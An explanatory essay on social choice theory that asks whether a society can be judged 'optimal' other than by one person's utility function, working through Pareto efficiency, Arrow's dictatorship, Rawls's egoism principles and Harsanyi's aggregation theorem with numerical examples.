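# Whose Utility Function Should a Shared Society Optimise?

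## What the objection says and the terms it needs

Social choice theory studies how a group whose members want different things can reach one decision or one ranking of the options. The Marquis de Condorcet examined majority voting in the eighteenth century, and utilitarians since Jeremy Bentham have held that a society should maximise its members' total happiness. In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins objected that no empirical test can compare one person's gain in utility with another's. Later economists, including Abram Bergson in 1938, Kenneth Arrow in 1951 and Amartya Sen from 1970 on, had to decide how much anyone can conclude about a good society without such comparisons, or how to restore them.

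An agent here is anything with preferences over outcomes, whether a person, a group or a designed system. A social arrangement is a set of rules or an outcome that several agents must live under together, such as a tax code or a cleaning rota in a shared flat.

### The objection

Judging a social arrangement to be good, or the best available, requires some ranking of arrangements, and the ranking a speaker has available is their own. "This society is optimal" may then mean only "this society is optimal for my utility function", and the same society may be a poor one by other people's utility functions. Optimising for everybody at once does not solve the problem, because one person's best arrangement is usually not another's, and any formula for trading the two off already contains a judgement about how much each person's gains count. Asking each person separately whether they are content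 is not enough either, since a person can be content with a plainly unfair share.

There are three claims in that paragraph, and a reader can accept one of them without the others.

One claim the objection can make is that an arrangement can be best for one agent and bad for others. Hardly anyone denies this, and a single example proves it. The claim mainly corrects a way of speaking, since calling an arrangement "best" without saying for whom leaves the statement incomplete. It does not accuse anyone of selfishness, though people often hear it that way. A utility function can reflect anything an agent cares about, including equality, the sick, or keeping old customs alive. Two people who want only justice can therefore have different utility functions if they disagree about what justice requires, and the objection applies to them as much as to two flatmates who both want the larger room.

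The claim that there is no neutral way to merge differing utility functions is far stronger. Arrow accepted something close to it, writing that "it seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to the utility of another (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem*, 2014). There are many ways of merging, and the dispute is over whether any of them is neutral, meaning that it needs no judgement beyond what the agents' own preferences supply. The usual diagnosis, that the missing ingredient is a comparison between persons, is also disputed. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (Baccelli 2022) examines the once popular view that social choice needs interpersonal comparisons of welfare, and concludes that the view is false on a narrow reading but survives, with revision, on a broader one.

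Finally, agents can each be satisfied while the whole is unfair. Suppose that one person is happy with cheap food and another is satisfied only by caviar. If each is given that food, both are satisfied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* uses this case to cast doubt on the idea that equal satisfaction is fair treatment, since the modest eater gets less because he asks for less. The doubt grows if he asks for less because he has never had the chance of more. Better measurement would not remove the doubt, because somebody who thinks utilities are easy to compare can still think that satisfaction is the wrong test of fairness, just as a utilitarian can accept that an arrangement is bad for Ben and still add up utilities.

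The phrase "optimised for my utility" has no canonical source and covers a family of arguments, some much more careful than others. The family includes John Rawls's remarks on what he called first-person dictatorship, and Arrow's theorem that no rule for building a social ranking from individual rankings alone can meet a short list of mild-looking conditions. It also includes informal arguments. In an online discussion, *Why do we assume that any AGI can meaningfully be described as a utility maximizer?*, one commenter asks what it would mean for the United States to turn itself into a utility maximiser, and can imagine only that one individual "enforces his will on everyone else". A forum post, *Conceptual problems with utility functions*, offers as a strong intuition the broader claim that the picture of an agent as maximising a utility function is wrong except in special cases, such as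 a world with only one agent.

### What the numbers mean

Ana, Ben and Chloe must share one of four arrangements, P, Q, R and S. They might be dividing up a flat or writing a constitution. Their utilities are these:

| Arrangement | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Q | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| R | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| S | 4 | 7 | 5 |

Each column is one agent's utility function, which gives one arrangement a number at least as high as another's exactly when the agent likes it at least as much. From best to worst, Ana ranks the four arrangements P, R, S, Q, and Ben ranks them Q, S, R, P. Chloe likes R and S equally, then Q, then P. An agent's preferences can be represented this way only if she can compare any two arrangements and, whenever she likes x at least as much as y and y at least as much as z, she also likes x at least as much as z.

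Utility is *ordinal* if the numbers represent only a ranking. Any other numbers in the same order then represent that ranking equally well. Squaring Ana's 10, 5, 4 and 3 gives 100, 25, 16 and 9, which is the same ordinal utility function.

With *cardinal* utility, the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities also have meaning. The standard way to define those sizes is through gambles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that if an agent's preferences among lotteries satisfy four axioms, the outcomes can be assigned utilities so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. Two of the axioms are the ordering requirements just given, applied to lotteries. The third, continuity, requires that for any outcome ranked between two others, some gamble on those two is exactly as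 good as the middle one. The fourth, independence, requires that mixing the same third prospect into two lotteries, with the same probability, never reverses the preference between them.

Ana's utility for R is 5, which is also the expected utility of a lottery that gives her P with probability 2/7 and Q with probability 5/7: (2/7 × 10) + (5/7 × 3) = 5. This means she is indifferent between getting R for certain and taking that gamble on her best and worst outcomes. The 5 does not measure how much pleasure R would give her, and it implies nothing about Ben.

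If we multiply all of Ana's numbers by ten and add a hundred, P becomes 200, R 150, S 140 and Q 130. The gamble is now worth (2/7 × 200) + (5/7 × 130) = 150, which is still the value of R. In general, if *u* is a utility function and *v* = *au* + *b*, with *a* positive, then the expected value of *v* for any lottery is *a* times the expected value of *u*, plus *b*, so every pair of lotteries stays in the same order. (A negative *a* would reverse the ranking.) Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. They have different zeros and different-sized degrees, but switching between them doesn't change how hot anything is. Squaring the numbers, however, can change the order of lotteries. If we square Ana's original numbers, the gamble is worth 35 and R is worth 25, so Ana would appear to prefer the gamble, which she does not.

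The zero point and the unit of a cardinal utility function are therefore arbitrary, which is harmless for one agent but matters when we compare two. If we multiply Ben's column by ten, so that it reads 20, 100, 50, 70, his preferences stay the same, including those over gambles. Yet a move from R to P, which raises Ana's utility by 5, lowers Ben's by 3 on the old numbers and by 30 on the new ones. Weighing Ana's gain against Ben's loss now gives a different answer, although nothing about either of them has changed. To get a stable answer, we have to fix a welfare weight, the factor by which one agent's utility is multiplied before utilities are added, and Ben's preferences do not determine it. This arithmetic is the best support for the claim that nobody can merge utility functions neutrally.

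If Ben's column changes from 2, 10, 5, 7 to 20, 100, 50, 70, the measurement scale may have changed, or Ben may really be better off under every arrangement. Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, point out that the usual framework for utility numbers does not distinguish between these two kinds of change, and they propose a more general one that explicitly accounts for the scales.

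For now, this section assumes that the numbers in the table are comparable across the three agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this assumption cardinal measurability with full interpersonal comparability. It allows rescaling only by multiplying every entry in the table by the same positive number and adding the same constant to every entry, so Ben's numbers can't be rescaled alone. Under this assumption, it makes sense to say that Ana is better off under P than Ben is, and that she gains more from a move from R to P than Ben loses. This is a large assumption, and a later section questions it.

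### Why efficiency cannot decide

A Pareto improvement is a change that at least one agent prefers and none disprefers. An arrangement that allows no such change is Pareto optimal, or, in the economists' word, efficient. (Some authors use a weaker principle, which ranks one arrangement above another only if every agent strictly prefers it.)

All four arrangements are Pareto optimal. Any move from P hurts Ana, who has her highest number there, and any move from Q hurts Ben for the same reason. From R, a move to P hurts Ben and Chloe, while a move to Q or S hurts Ana. From S, a move to P hurts Ben and Chloe, a move to Q hurts Ana and Chloe, and a move to R hurts Ben.

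P is Ana's favourite by a wide margin, and it is the worst of the four for both Ben and Chloe. They can't object to it on grounds of efficiency, because every alternative is worse for Ana. They could object on those grounds to an arrangement worth 4 to each of the three, because R is better for everybody. If Ana's utility under S were 5 instead of 4, S would be a Pareto improvement on R, because Ben would gain and nobody would lose. But with the utilities as they are, any change from one of the four arrangements to another makes somebody worse off, so choosing between them requires a criterion other than efficiency.

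The great attraction of the Pareto test is that it compares each agent's numbers only with that agent's other numbers, so rescaling Ben's numbers doesn't change the verdict. This is why the "new welfare economics" of John Hicks, Nicholas Kaldor and Tibor Scitovsky, which gave up comparisons of utility between persons, had little else to rely on. But most public policies hurt some people for the benefit of others, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* says the Pareto principle "remains generally silent" about these.

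In 1939 Kaldor and Hicks tried to extend the Pareto test. On Kaldor's criterion, a change is an improvement if those who gain from it *could* compensate those who lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two flaws in such tests. The first is that the same test can rank A above B and also B above A. The second concerns whether the gainers actually pay. If they do, everybody ends up better off and the plain Pareto test would have been enough. If they don't, the losers are still worse off, even though they could have been compensated. The second flaw seems decisive against using the test as a standard of fairness, even if it is useful for costing a bridge.

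The same problem arises in the Ultimatum Game, not just in a table with four rows. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. If each player only wants more money, every division of the full sum is Pareto optimal, including ninety-nine to one. *Conceptual problems with utility functions* uses the game to make the point that there are many Pareto optimal outcomes and no clear way to choose between them.

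### Rules for everyone, and dictators

A social welfare function, a rule that turns all the agents' preferences or utilities into one ranking of arrangements, could be used to choose between them. Economists have used the term in two ways. Bergson and Paul Samuelson used it for a formula, *W*(*U*₁(*x*), …, *U*ₙ(*x*)), which takes the utility of each of the *n* agents in a social state *x* and returns a value for that state. The shape of *W* depends on the ethical view it expresses.

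Arrow asked for less information about the agents but more from the rule. His social welfare functions use only the agents' rankings, without any numbers. But the rule has to be settled before anyone knows what the agents want, so it must return a social ranking for every profile, which is a list with one ranking for each agent. With three alternatives there are 13 possible rankings, including ties, and so 2,197 profiles for three people. For Ana, Ben and Chloe, with four arrangements, there are 75 possible rankings and 421,875 profiles, of which the table above represents one.

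In social choice theory, a dictatorship is a rule under which the social ranking follows one agent's strict preferences whatever the others want. The others can affect the ranking only where the dictator is indifferent. If Chloe were the dictator, society would have to rank R and S above Q, and Q above P, but Ana's and Ben's preferences could still settle the order of R and S.

Dictatorship in this sense is a property of the rule across all profiles, so it can't be inferred from a single result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Aanund Hylland made this point against theorists who considered only one profile. If the social ranking matches one person's preferences, the procedure may still have been perfectly democratic, with that person simply on the winning side every time. The encyclopedia adds the case of Zelig, who has no preferences of his own and adopts those of whoever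 sits nearest. On a committee of three that decides by majority vote, Zelig and his neighbour always agree, so their shared preference always wins. Zelig is therefore a dictator by the formal definition, although he only copies his neighbour. This can happen because his habit restricts which profiles can occur. Where every profile is possible, a dictator's preferences prevail even when everybody else has the opposite preferences.

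The complaint that a society is "optimised for my utility" can thus be about an outcome or about a rule, and each needs different evidence. If Ana, Ben and Chloe end up living under P, the table shows that this outcome suits Ana best and the other two worst, but not that Ana rules. To show that she rules, we would need to know what the three would have ended up with if she had wanted something else.

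## The view that each agent may judge society by its own utility function

On this view, Ana may call P the best of the four arrangements even though she knows it is the worst for both Ben and Chloe. The argument is that the only ranking she has is her own. If she cares about Ben and Chloe, her ranking already reflects that concern, so nobody needs to add it afterwards. If someone offers her a rule for weighing the three of them fairly, she will use her own values to decide whether it is a good rule. Her own ranking therefore seems to be the only standard she can act on, and anyone who proposes a higher standard is proposing one based on their own values.

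A commenter in an online discussion about comparing utilities defended this position. His opponent had argued that people who won't trade off one person's preferences against another's have no way to choose between a charity that saves a few lives in Argentina and one that saves many lives in Brazil. The commenter replied that he did have an opinion about the charities, but would not claim that it expressed anything except his own preferences, since he had access to his own feelings about the lives saved but not to the utility of the people living them. The weight he gave people fell roughly with the square of how distant he felt from them, and he counted what he thought they *should* prefer. He didn't recommend this to anyone else, and he denied that there was any function everybody should use.

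The opponent conceded that every altruist may have their own way of weighing people. But many altruists may find the same considerations persuasive, and a person can try to respect other people's preferences without knowing them exactly.

John Harsanyi, an economist and one of the best-known modern utilitarians, made a similar concession. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), he discussed Bergson's term "social welfare function" and remarked that "everybody will have a social welfare function of his own", except where people's value judgements happen to coincide. He added in a note that by "social" preferences he always meant a given individual's judgements about social welfare. So a utilitarian can agree that every judgement of a society is some individual's judgement.

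### Whose function it is and what it contains

We cannot tell what Ana wants just from knowing that a utility function is hers. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, distinguishes interests *in* a self from interests *of* a self. Everyone's interests are interests of a self, because somebody has them, but they are interests in a self only if their object is something like the person's own wealth, position or prestige.

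To see how much the contents matter, let the numbers in the table of four arrangements stand for what each of the three wants for themselves, leaving out any concern for the others, and keep the assumption that the numbers are comparable. Suppose that Ana gives half her weight to herself and a quarter to each of the others. P then scores (½ × 10) + (¼ × 2) + (¼ × 2) = 6, while Q, R and S score 5 each. She still picks P. If Ben and Chloe are exactly as generous as she is, the three of them judge the arrangements like this:

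| Arrangement | Ana's judgement | Ben's judgement | Chloe's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Q | 5 | 6.75 | 5.25 |
| R | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| S | 5 | 5.75 | 5.25 |

Nobody here is selfish in the ordinary sense, but Ana wants P, Ben wants Q, and Chloe is torn between Q and S. Harsanyi (1977) points out in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* that altruists can conflict as easily as egoists if their altruistic goals diverge.

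Ana keeps choosing P as long as she gives herself more than five-twelfths of the total weight and splits the rest equally. Below that, she switches to Q, which gives her less than any other arrangement. So "best by Ana's lights" can mean the arrangement that suits her most or the one that suits her least, depending on how much weight she gives herself, which the phrase doesn't specify.

When an arrangement covers a whole country, a fairly selfish person can judge it by her own utility function and still favour a generous society. *A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications* models each person as maximising their own welfare plus a weighted sum of everybody else's. In its example, there are ten million rich people and ten million poor ones, the rich are a hundred times wealthier, and a poor person is assumed to gain about a hundred times as much welfare from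 $100 as a rich person loses by giving it up. A rich citizen who gives each stranger a thousandth of the weight she gives herself won't donate $100 privately, because she loses 1 unit and values the poor person's gain at only 0.1. But she will vote for a law that takes $100 from every rich person, herself included, and sends it to the poor. To oppose the law on these grounds, she would have to give each stranger less than about a billionth of the weight she gives herself.

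People can also care about others in different ways. The commenter gave weight to what he thought people should want, whereas Harsanyi insists on judging another person's position by that person's own tastes. In his example, someone who hates seafood tries to estimate how much a fish lover enjoys fish. If Ana judges Ben's position by her own tastes instead of his, she can weigh him equally with herself and still choose badly for him.

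The egoist may answer that Ana helps Ben only for the satisfaction it gives her. Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, calls a view of this sort absurd. Parents who make great sacrifices for their children may be glad to do so, he says, but they do it mainly for the children's happiness. Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian philosopher, points out in *The Myth of Egoism* (1999) that the principle that we should take the means to our ends doesn't determine what our ends should be. It doesn't require us to maximise our own satisfaction, or to prefer that maximum when it conflicts with a particular desire. Egoists who equate their principle with practical rationality have therefore assumed a substantive view of what is good. Korsgaard does not conclude that this view is incoherent, only that egoists need to argue for it.

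Even an agent with a firm ranking of social arrangements may lack any right to impose it. The philosopher Carlsmith imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people who spend their own money on making paperclips, which they keep in their back gardens. An agent who ranks whole worlds may well prefer one where the sect did something more worthwhile. Carlsmith calls preferences about what others do within their own sphere "meddling preferences", and argues that a liberal needs more than a difference in preferences to justify interfering. He also thinks that decent values give some weight to what other people want simply because they want it, though he would not let their preferences decide everything, partly because some people are sadists. Ana's utility function could include this kind of restraint, but the argument that she must use her own function does not show that it must.

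### Rawls's three forms of egoism

The best possible terms for any one person, Rawls observes, would be for everybody else to help further that person's conception of the good, whatever it turned out to be. He lists three egoistic principles for a society. Under *first-person dictatorship*, everyone is to serve my interests. Under the *free-rider* principle, everyone is to act justly except me, if I choose not to. Under *general egoism*, everyone may advance their own interests as they please. (The first is a moral principle that somebody might propose, whereas dictatorship in social choice theory is a property of a voting rule.)

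Rawls then proposes five formal conditions for principles of right. They must be general, meaning that we can state them without proper names or descriptions rigged to pick out a particular person. They must be universal, meaning that they apply to everyone and would not defeat themselves if everyone acted on them. Everyone must be able to know which principles are in force. The principles must rank conflicting claims, and they must be final, with no higher standard to appeal to.

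First-person dictatorship passes the test of universality, because everyone could serve Ana. Rawls allows that the results might not be bad, depending on what the dictator wants. If Ana weighed all three equally, for example, she would impose Q on herself. But the principle fails the test of generality, because nobody can state it without "me" or "Ana". The free-rider principle also fails this test, because it needs a name or a pronoun to identify the person who is exempt.

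Ana might try to get round the condition by proposing that whoever signed the lease first should decide, knowing that she did. Rawls's ban on rigged descriptions is meant to prevent this, but he admits that defining a general property raises deep philosophical difficulties. He also allows that a general principle can favour one party. He accepts John Locke's principle that a created being must obey its creator as perfectly general, although on Locke's view of the world it gives authority to God alone. So the condition easily rules out Ana's use of a pronoun, but to rule out her lease rule we would have to judge whether signing first is a relevant difference or just a way to pick her out without naming her.

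General egoism avoids this problem because it can be stated without naming anyone. Rawls excludes it because it does not order conflicting claims. If Ana may pursue P and Ben may pursue Q, the principle ranks neither claim above the other, so force and cunning will settle the matter. A fight would rank the claims by each side's power to threaten, but Rawls does not accept that kind of ordering, because people adopt principles of justice precisely to avoid the appeal to force.

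Whether this refutes the egoist depends on where the five conditions come from. Rawls refuses to derive them from the meaning of "right" or "morality", because he thinks a definition cannot settle a fundamental question. He bases them on the purpose that principles of justice serve, and on how reasonable the whole theory turns out to be. An egoist who doesn't share that purpose can reject the conditions. Rawls concedes this, writing that egoism is "logically consistent and in this sense not irrational", though it conflicts with what we intuitively regard as the moral point of view. According to *Egoism* (2014), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, Rawls thereby seems to give up a traditional aim of Kantian philosophy, which was to defeat the egoist by showing that reason requires morality.

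### Whether conflicting demands refute each other

Ben can answer Ana by making the same demand. If her preference for P is a reason for all three to adopt P, his preference for Q is just as good a reason to adopt Q, and they can't adopt both. The strength of this reply depends on what Ana has claimed.

If Ana claims that a society ought to adopt whatever arrangement some member ranks first, she must accept that it ought to adopt both P, her first choice, and Q, Ben's. No society can adopt both, so the argument works against this version of her view. But Ana may claim only that P is best by her utility function. Ben can say that Q is best by his, and both statements are true. Similarly, two chess players who each want to win are in conflict, but they don't contradict each other. An egoist can therefore accept everything in Ben's reply without giving up any belief.

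Appeals to universality run into the same difficulty. Harsanyi, following Kant, says that if I believe other people should repay the money they borrow from me, I must admit that I should repay what I borrow from them. The Oxford philosopher Hare applies a similar test to the free-rider in *Ethical theory and utilitarianism*. In a power crisis, a man is tempted to use electricity against the government's instructions, since his small use will make no difference. Hare asks himself whether he is prepared to permit others to do this while he goes without, and answers that he is not. Both arguments work against someone who says "should" and means it for everyone. They don't work against a consistent egoist, who wants his loans repaid and his neighbours to save electricity but does not claim that anyone *should* do anything.

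This view is consistent, but if "best" means "best by Ana's utility function", Ben can agree that P is best and still have no reason to vote for it. Ana has only told him something about herself. To win his consent, she must offer him something he wants or find a standard that he also accepts, and in either case she is no longer relying on her own ranking. Rawls gives general egoism a similar role, as the situation the parties would be left in if they failed to agree on anything. The symmetry argument therefore allows Ana to judge society by her own utility function, but it also means that her judgement has no authority over Ben.

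### Two sets of preferences in one person

So far Ana has had a single ranking, in which her concern for others competes with her concern for herself. Harsanyi thought that a person has two rankings. In 1955 he called them *subjective* and *ethical* preferences, and in 1977 *personal* and *moral* ones. Subjective preferences guide everyday behaviour. They need not be selfish, but most people's give extra weight to their own interests and those of their family and friends. Ethical preferences are the ones a person has when taking an impartial attitude, and by definition they give everyone's interests equal weight.

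Harsanyi illustrates the difference between a personal preference and a moral judgement with a man who prefers capitalism to socialism because he is a millionaire under capitalism and would probably be a badly paid minor official under socialism. Harsanyi says this may be a very reasonable personal preference, but nobody would call it a moral judgement. To make a moral judgement, the man would have to choose as if he had an equal chance of occupying any position in either society, an idea closely related to Rawls's veil of ignorance. He doesn't have to forget that he is rich, as long as he tries to disregard it.

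Arrow had distinguished a person's *tastes*, which concern only his own consumption, from his *values*, which also include ethical considerations. Harsanyi thought this did not explain how someone could consistently accept a social ranking that conflicted with his own values. In his view, a man can morally disapprove of an unequal distribution of income that benefits him and still prefer it, or even fight for it. This is regrettable but not contradictory, because his moral judgement and his preference belong to different rankings.

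Ana gets her ethical ranking by averaging the three columns. P gets about 4.7, Q 5.7, R 5 and S 5.3, so she ethically prefers Q while subjectively preferring P. Ben and Chloe also ethically prefer Q if they accept the same numbers. Harsanyi expected this agreement only among people who agree on the facts and on how to convert one person's utility into another's, and he acknowledged that people may disagree on these. If Ana sincerely believes that Ben's numbers are twice as large as they should be, she halves his column, and the totals become 13 for P, 12 for Q and 12.5 each for R and S. She then ethically prefers P, without having favoured herself in the calculation.

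The distinction weakens the claim that "best by my lights" is the only standard Ana can act on, since she has two standards of her own. A defender could reply that whichever one she acts on shows what her real utility function is. Korsgaard's criticism of instrumental reasoning applies to this reply. She argues that if nobody can violate a principle by their own lights, it only describes how people behave, not how they ought to behave. If all of Ana's choices count as following her utility function by definition, she can't use it to decide between her two rankings. Harsanyi, however, gives her no reason to follow the ethical one. He says himself that moral preferences may have little influence on everyday behaviour and may guide a person's thinking only at rare moments.

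### Counting people who care about each other

If people's utility functions already include their concern for others, adding those functions up gives extra weight to anyone whom others care about. Suppose that Ana cares only about herself, while Ben and Chloe are fond of her and each add half of her personal utility to their own. Without the fondness, the totals are 14 for P, 17 for Q, 15 for R and 16 for S, so Q wins. With it, P wins with 24, and the other three get 20 each, even though Ben still ranks P last and Chloe still prefers R to P. P wins because Ana's personal utility now counts twice, once in her own function and half each in Ben's and Chloe's.

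The essay that began the online discussion illustrates this problem with five siblings. Four of them give each other sibling's utility a weight of 0.1, and the eldest, Primus, gives each of the others 0.2. Since caring about a sibling includes caring about whatever that sibling cares about, we have to solve for all five utilities at once. Secundus starts out caring equally about Primus and Tertius, but he ends up giving a weight of about 0.161 to what Primus wants for himself and 0.176 to what Tertius wants for himself, because by caring about Primus he takes on Primus's strong concern for Tertius.

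The essay's author thought this unfair to Primus. The perfectly selfish person does best under such a scheme, because altruists help and get nothing back, so people have an incentive not to become altruists. The author compared utilitarianism to a coalition that grows by admitting new members and averaging everyone's utility functions. If some newcomers learned to care about the coalition before joining, their original wants count for even less after the averaging. One remedy is to let siblings care only about what the others want for themselves. Secundus then gives Primus and Tertius a weight of 0.1 each. This only partly solves the problem, because the sum of all five utilities still gives a weight of 1.4 to Primus's personal wants and 1.5 to those of each of the others.

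A critic in the same discussion saw no problem to fix. If Primus really wants his siblings to do well, helping them already satisfies part of what he wants, so a group trying to satisfy its members as far as possible *should* spend less on his private wishes. The critic added that the remedy fails to respect people's preferences, because someone who cares about Tertius normally cares about the people Tertius loves. The critic agreed that bad incentives matter but thought they should affect how the group acts, not what it counts as good. The author accepted the point about respecting preferences and admitted not knowing how to balance it against the worry about exploitation.

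The critic seems right that Primus may be perfectly content with a result that gives him little, but the author seems right that his contentment does not show that his siblings have treated him fairly. The critic's reasoning also has an unwelcome consequence when people dislike each other. If the group must count every preference about other people, it must count those of Ben's enemy, who wants the exact opposite of whatever Ben wants. Once this enemy joins the group, any change that Ben would welcome makes the enemy worse off, so it cannot be a Pareto improvement.

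In a note to *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi says that the social utility function should exclude all external preferences, meaning preferences about what happens to other people. Ana then gets no extra weight because Ben is fond of her, and the hostility of Ben's enemy doesn't count against him. But this rule can also reject a choice that everyone supports. The primer on caring describes two parents considering an expensive toy for their child. The toy is worth 10 to the child, and paying for half of it costs each parent 9. Each parent cares about the child's welfare as much as their own, but not about the other parent's, so each comes out 1 ahead and all three family members want the toy. A planner who counts only what each person gets for themselves would reject the purchase, because it produces a net loss of 8.

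It is hard to say on whose behalf the planner would be objecting. Harsanyi insists that altruistic desires are genuine and not a roundabout way of seeking one's own happiness, yet his proposal excludes them from any calculation of what is best for society. If someone's deepest wish is that the sick should get proper care, the calculation would leave out that wish while including her preferences about her own dinner.

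## The view that society should maximise a sum of utilities

Ana's ethical preference for Q came from averaging the three columns. She could have combined them in another impartial way, such as multiplying the numbers or looking only at the lowest, so impartiality alone does not explain why she should add. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi gave an argument for adding that doesn't assume anyone is impartial. It relies on the axioms of rational choice under risk and on a weak form of respect for unanimity.

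### The aggregation theorem

Take a fixed group of agents, a set of social arrangements, and all the lotteries over those arrangements. Harsanyi assumes that each agent's preferences over the lotteries satisfy the expected-utility axioms, and that society's preferences over the same lotteries satisfy them too. ("Society" here stands for whoever judges on society's behalf.) He also assumes that if every agent is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society. Economists call this last condition Pareto indifference. Now choose for each agent *i* a utility function *u*ᵢ whose expected value represents that agent's preferences, and choose *W* for society in the same way. The theorem is that there are constants *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ and *b* such that, for every arrangement *x*,

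*W*(*x*) = *a*₁*u*₁(*x*) + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ(*x*) + *b*.

The constant *b* does not affect any choice, so social utility is in effect a weighted sum of the agents' utilities. Mongin (1994) calls this one of the "most fascinating results of early social choice theory".

*Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof for two people that needs very little mathematics. Suppose that Ana and Ben each receive one item from a list, and that each has a utility scale running from 0 for their worst item to 1 for their best. Let *W*(*a*, *b*) be the social utility of an outcome worth *a* to Ana and *b* to Ben. Since the zero point is arbitrary, we can set *W*(0, 0) at 0.

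1. Compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives (*a*, *b*) and tails gives (0, 0). In the other, heads gives (*a*, 0) and tails gives (0, *b*). Either way, Ana has an even chance of *a* and an even chance of 0, and Ben has an even chance of *b* and an even chance of 0. Both are indifferent, so society must be. Since society values a lottery at its expected utility, ½*W*(*a*, *b*) = ½*W*(*a*, 0) + ½*W*(0, *b*), and therefore *W*(*a*, *b*) = *W*(*a*, 0) + *W*(0, *b*).
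2. Ana is indifferent between getting *a* for certain and a gamble that gives her best item with probability *a* and her worst otherwise. If Ben gets his worst item in every case, he is indifferent too, and so is society. Hence *W*(*a*, 0) = *a* × *W*(1, 0). By the same reasoning, *W*(0, *b*) = *b* × *W*(0, 1).
3. Putting these together, *W*(*a*, *b*) = *a* × *W*(1, 0) + *b* × *W*(0, 1).

Ana's weight is *W*(1, 0), the social value of moving her from her worst item to her best while Ben keeps his worst. The proof does not determine its size.

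The proof also assumes that society can combine any item for Ana with any item for Ben. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that Harsanyi used this assumption from the start but stated it only in 1992, after Michael Resnik had pointed it out. Society cannot choose separately for people who share a flat or a constitution. The theorem holds without the assumption, but the proof then needs linear algebra, and more than one set of weights may fit. For instance, if Ana and Ben had identical utility functions, only the total of their weights would matter.

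Pareto indifference alone allows zero or negative weights. Pivato lists the effects of stronger conditions in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*. If society ranks one lottery at least as high as another whenever every agent does, no weight is negative, though some may be zero. If society also strictly prefers every Pareto improvement, all the weights are positive. If for each agent there are two lotteries that this agent ranks differently while everyone else is indifferent, the weights are unique up to a common factor.

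To see what the stronger conditions exclude, suppose that society gives each arrangement the utility of its worst-off member, so that P scores 2, Q 3, R 5 and S 4, and ranks lotteries by their expected score. These scores do form a weighted sum, because 40 − 3 × Ana's utility − 2 × Ben's − 2 × Chloe's yields exactly 2, 3, 5 and 4. All three weights are negative, and the consequences show up when society has to choose between these two lotteries:

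| | P with probability 1/13, otherwise S | Q with probability 4/13, otherwise R |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4.46 | 4.38 |
| Ben | 6.62 | 6.54 |
| Chloe | 4.77 | 4.69 |
| Society's score | 3.85 | 4.38 |

Ana, Ben and Chloe all prefer the first lottery, but society picks the second out of concern for whichever of them ends up worst off. Society could avoid this by working out each person's expected utility first and then looking at the lowest, but it would then violate the independence axiom. A forum post, *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, argues that adding a separate term for equality to the sum risks a choice that everybody opposes. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal for combining what people would want on reflection.) One commenter replied that the right response to someone who dislikes a theorem's conclusion is to ask which premise they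 dislike.

### Where the weights come from

Any positive weights are compatible with Harsanyi's assumptions and with the strongest of the Pareto conditions. For Ana, Ben and Chloe, each of the four arrangements comes out best under some such weights:

| Weights (Ana, Ben, Chloe) | P | Q | R | S | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 4.67 | 5.67 | 5 | 5.33 | Q |
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5 | 5.1 | S |
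| 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 5 | 4.9 | R |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 8.4 | 3.8 | 5 | 4.4 | P |

Chloe is indifferent between R and S, so R, the only arrangement that treats the three alike, ranks above S only if Ana's weight is more than twice Ben's. In the last row, society ranks the arrangements P, R, S, Q, exactly as Ana does. If we raised her weight to 0.998 and gave Ben and Chloe 0.001 each, society would still satisfy every axiom and prefer every Pareto improvement. Ben and Chloe would then affect the result only where Ana was indifferent or very nearly so. Under the weaker condition that permits zero weights, Ana could have all the weight, and Ben and Chloe would have no effect even where she was indifferent.

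So Harsanyi's theorem determines the form of the social utility function but not how much each agent counts, which is the question that matters most to Ben and Chloe.

Choosing units that make the weights equal does not help either. This is always possible because units are arbitrary. For example, weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 on the original table give the same ranking as equal weights on a table with Ana's column multiplied by eight. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, note that Harsanyi later took this approach, but object that no assumption of the theorem justifies it. They prefer his 1955 view that each observer brings a personal weighting.

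The best argument for equal weights adds the premise that if two people swap levels of well-being and nothing else changes, the result is neither better nor worse. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call this the Principle of Impartiality. Let *A*(*x*) and *B*(*x*) be Ana's and Ben's weighted utilities at well-being level *x*. The principle implies that Ana at *w* and Ben at *v* are together as good as Ana at *v* and Ben at *w*, so *A*(*w*) + *B*(*v*) = *A*(*v*) + *B*(*w*). Rearranging gives *B*(*v*) − *B*(*w*) = *A*(*v*) − *A*(*w*). Raising Ben from *w* to *v* therefore adds as much social value as doing the same for Ana, which rules out near-dictatorship. The premise is attractive, but it presupposes that we can tell when Ana and Ben are equally well off, and their preferences over lotteries do not contain that information.

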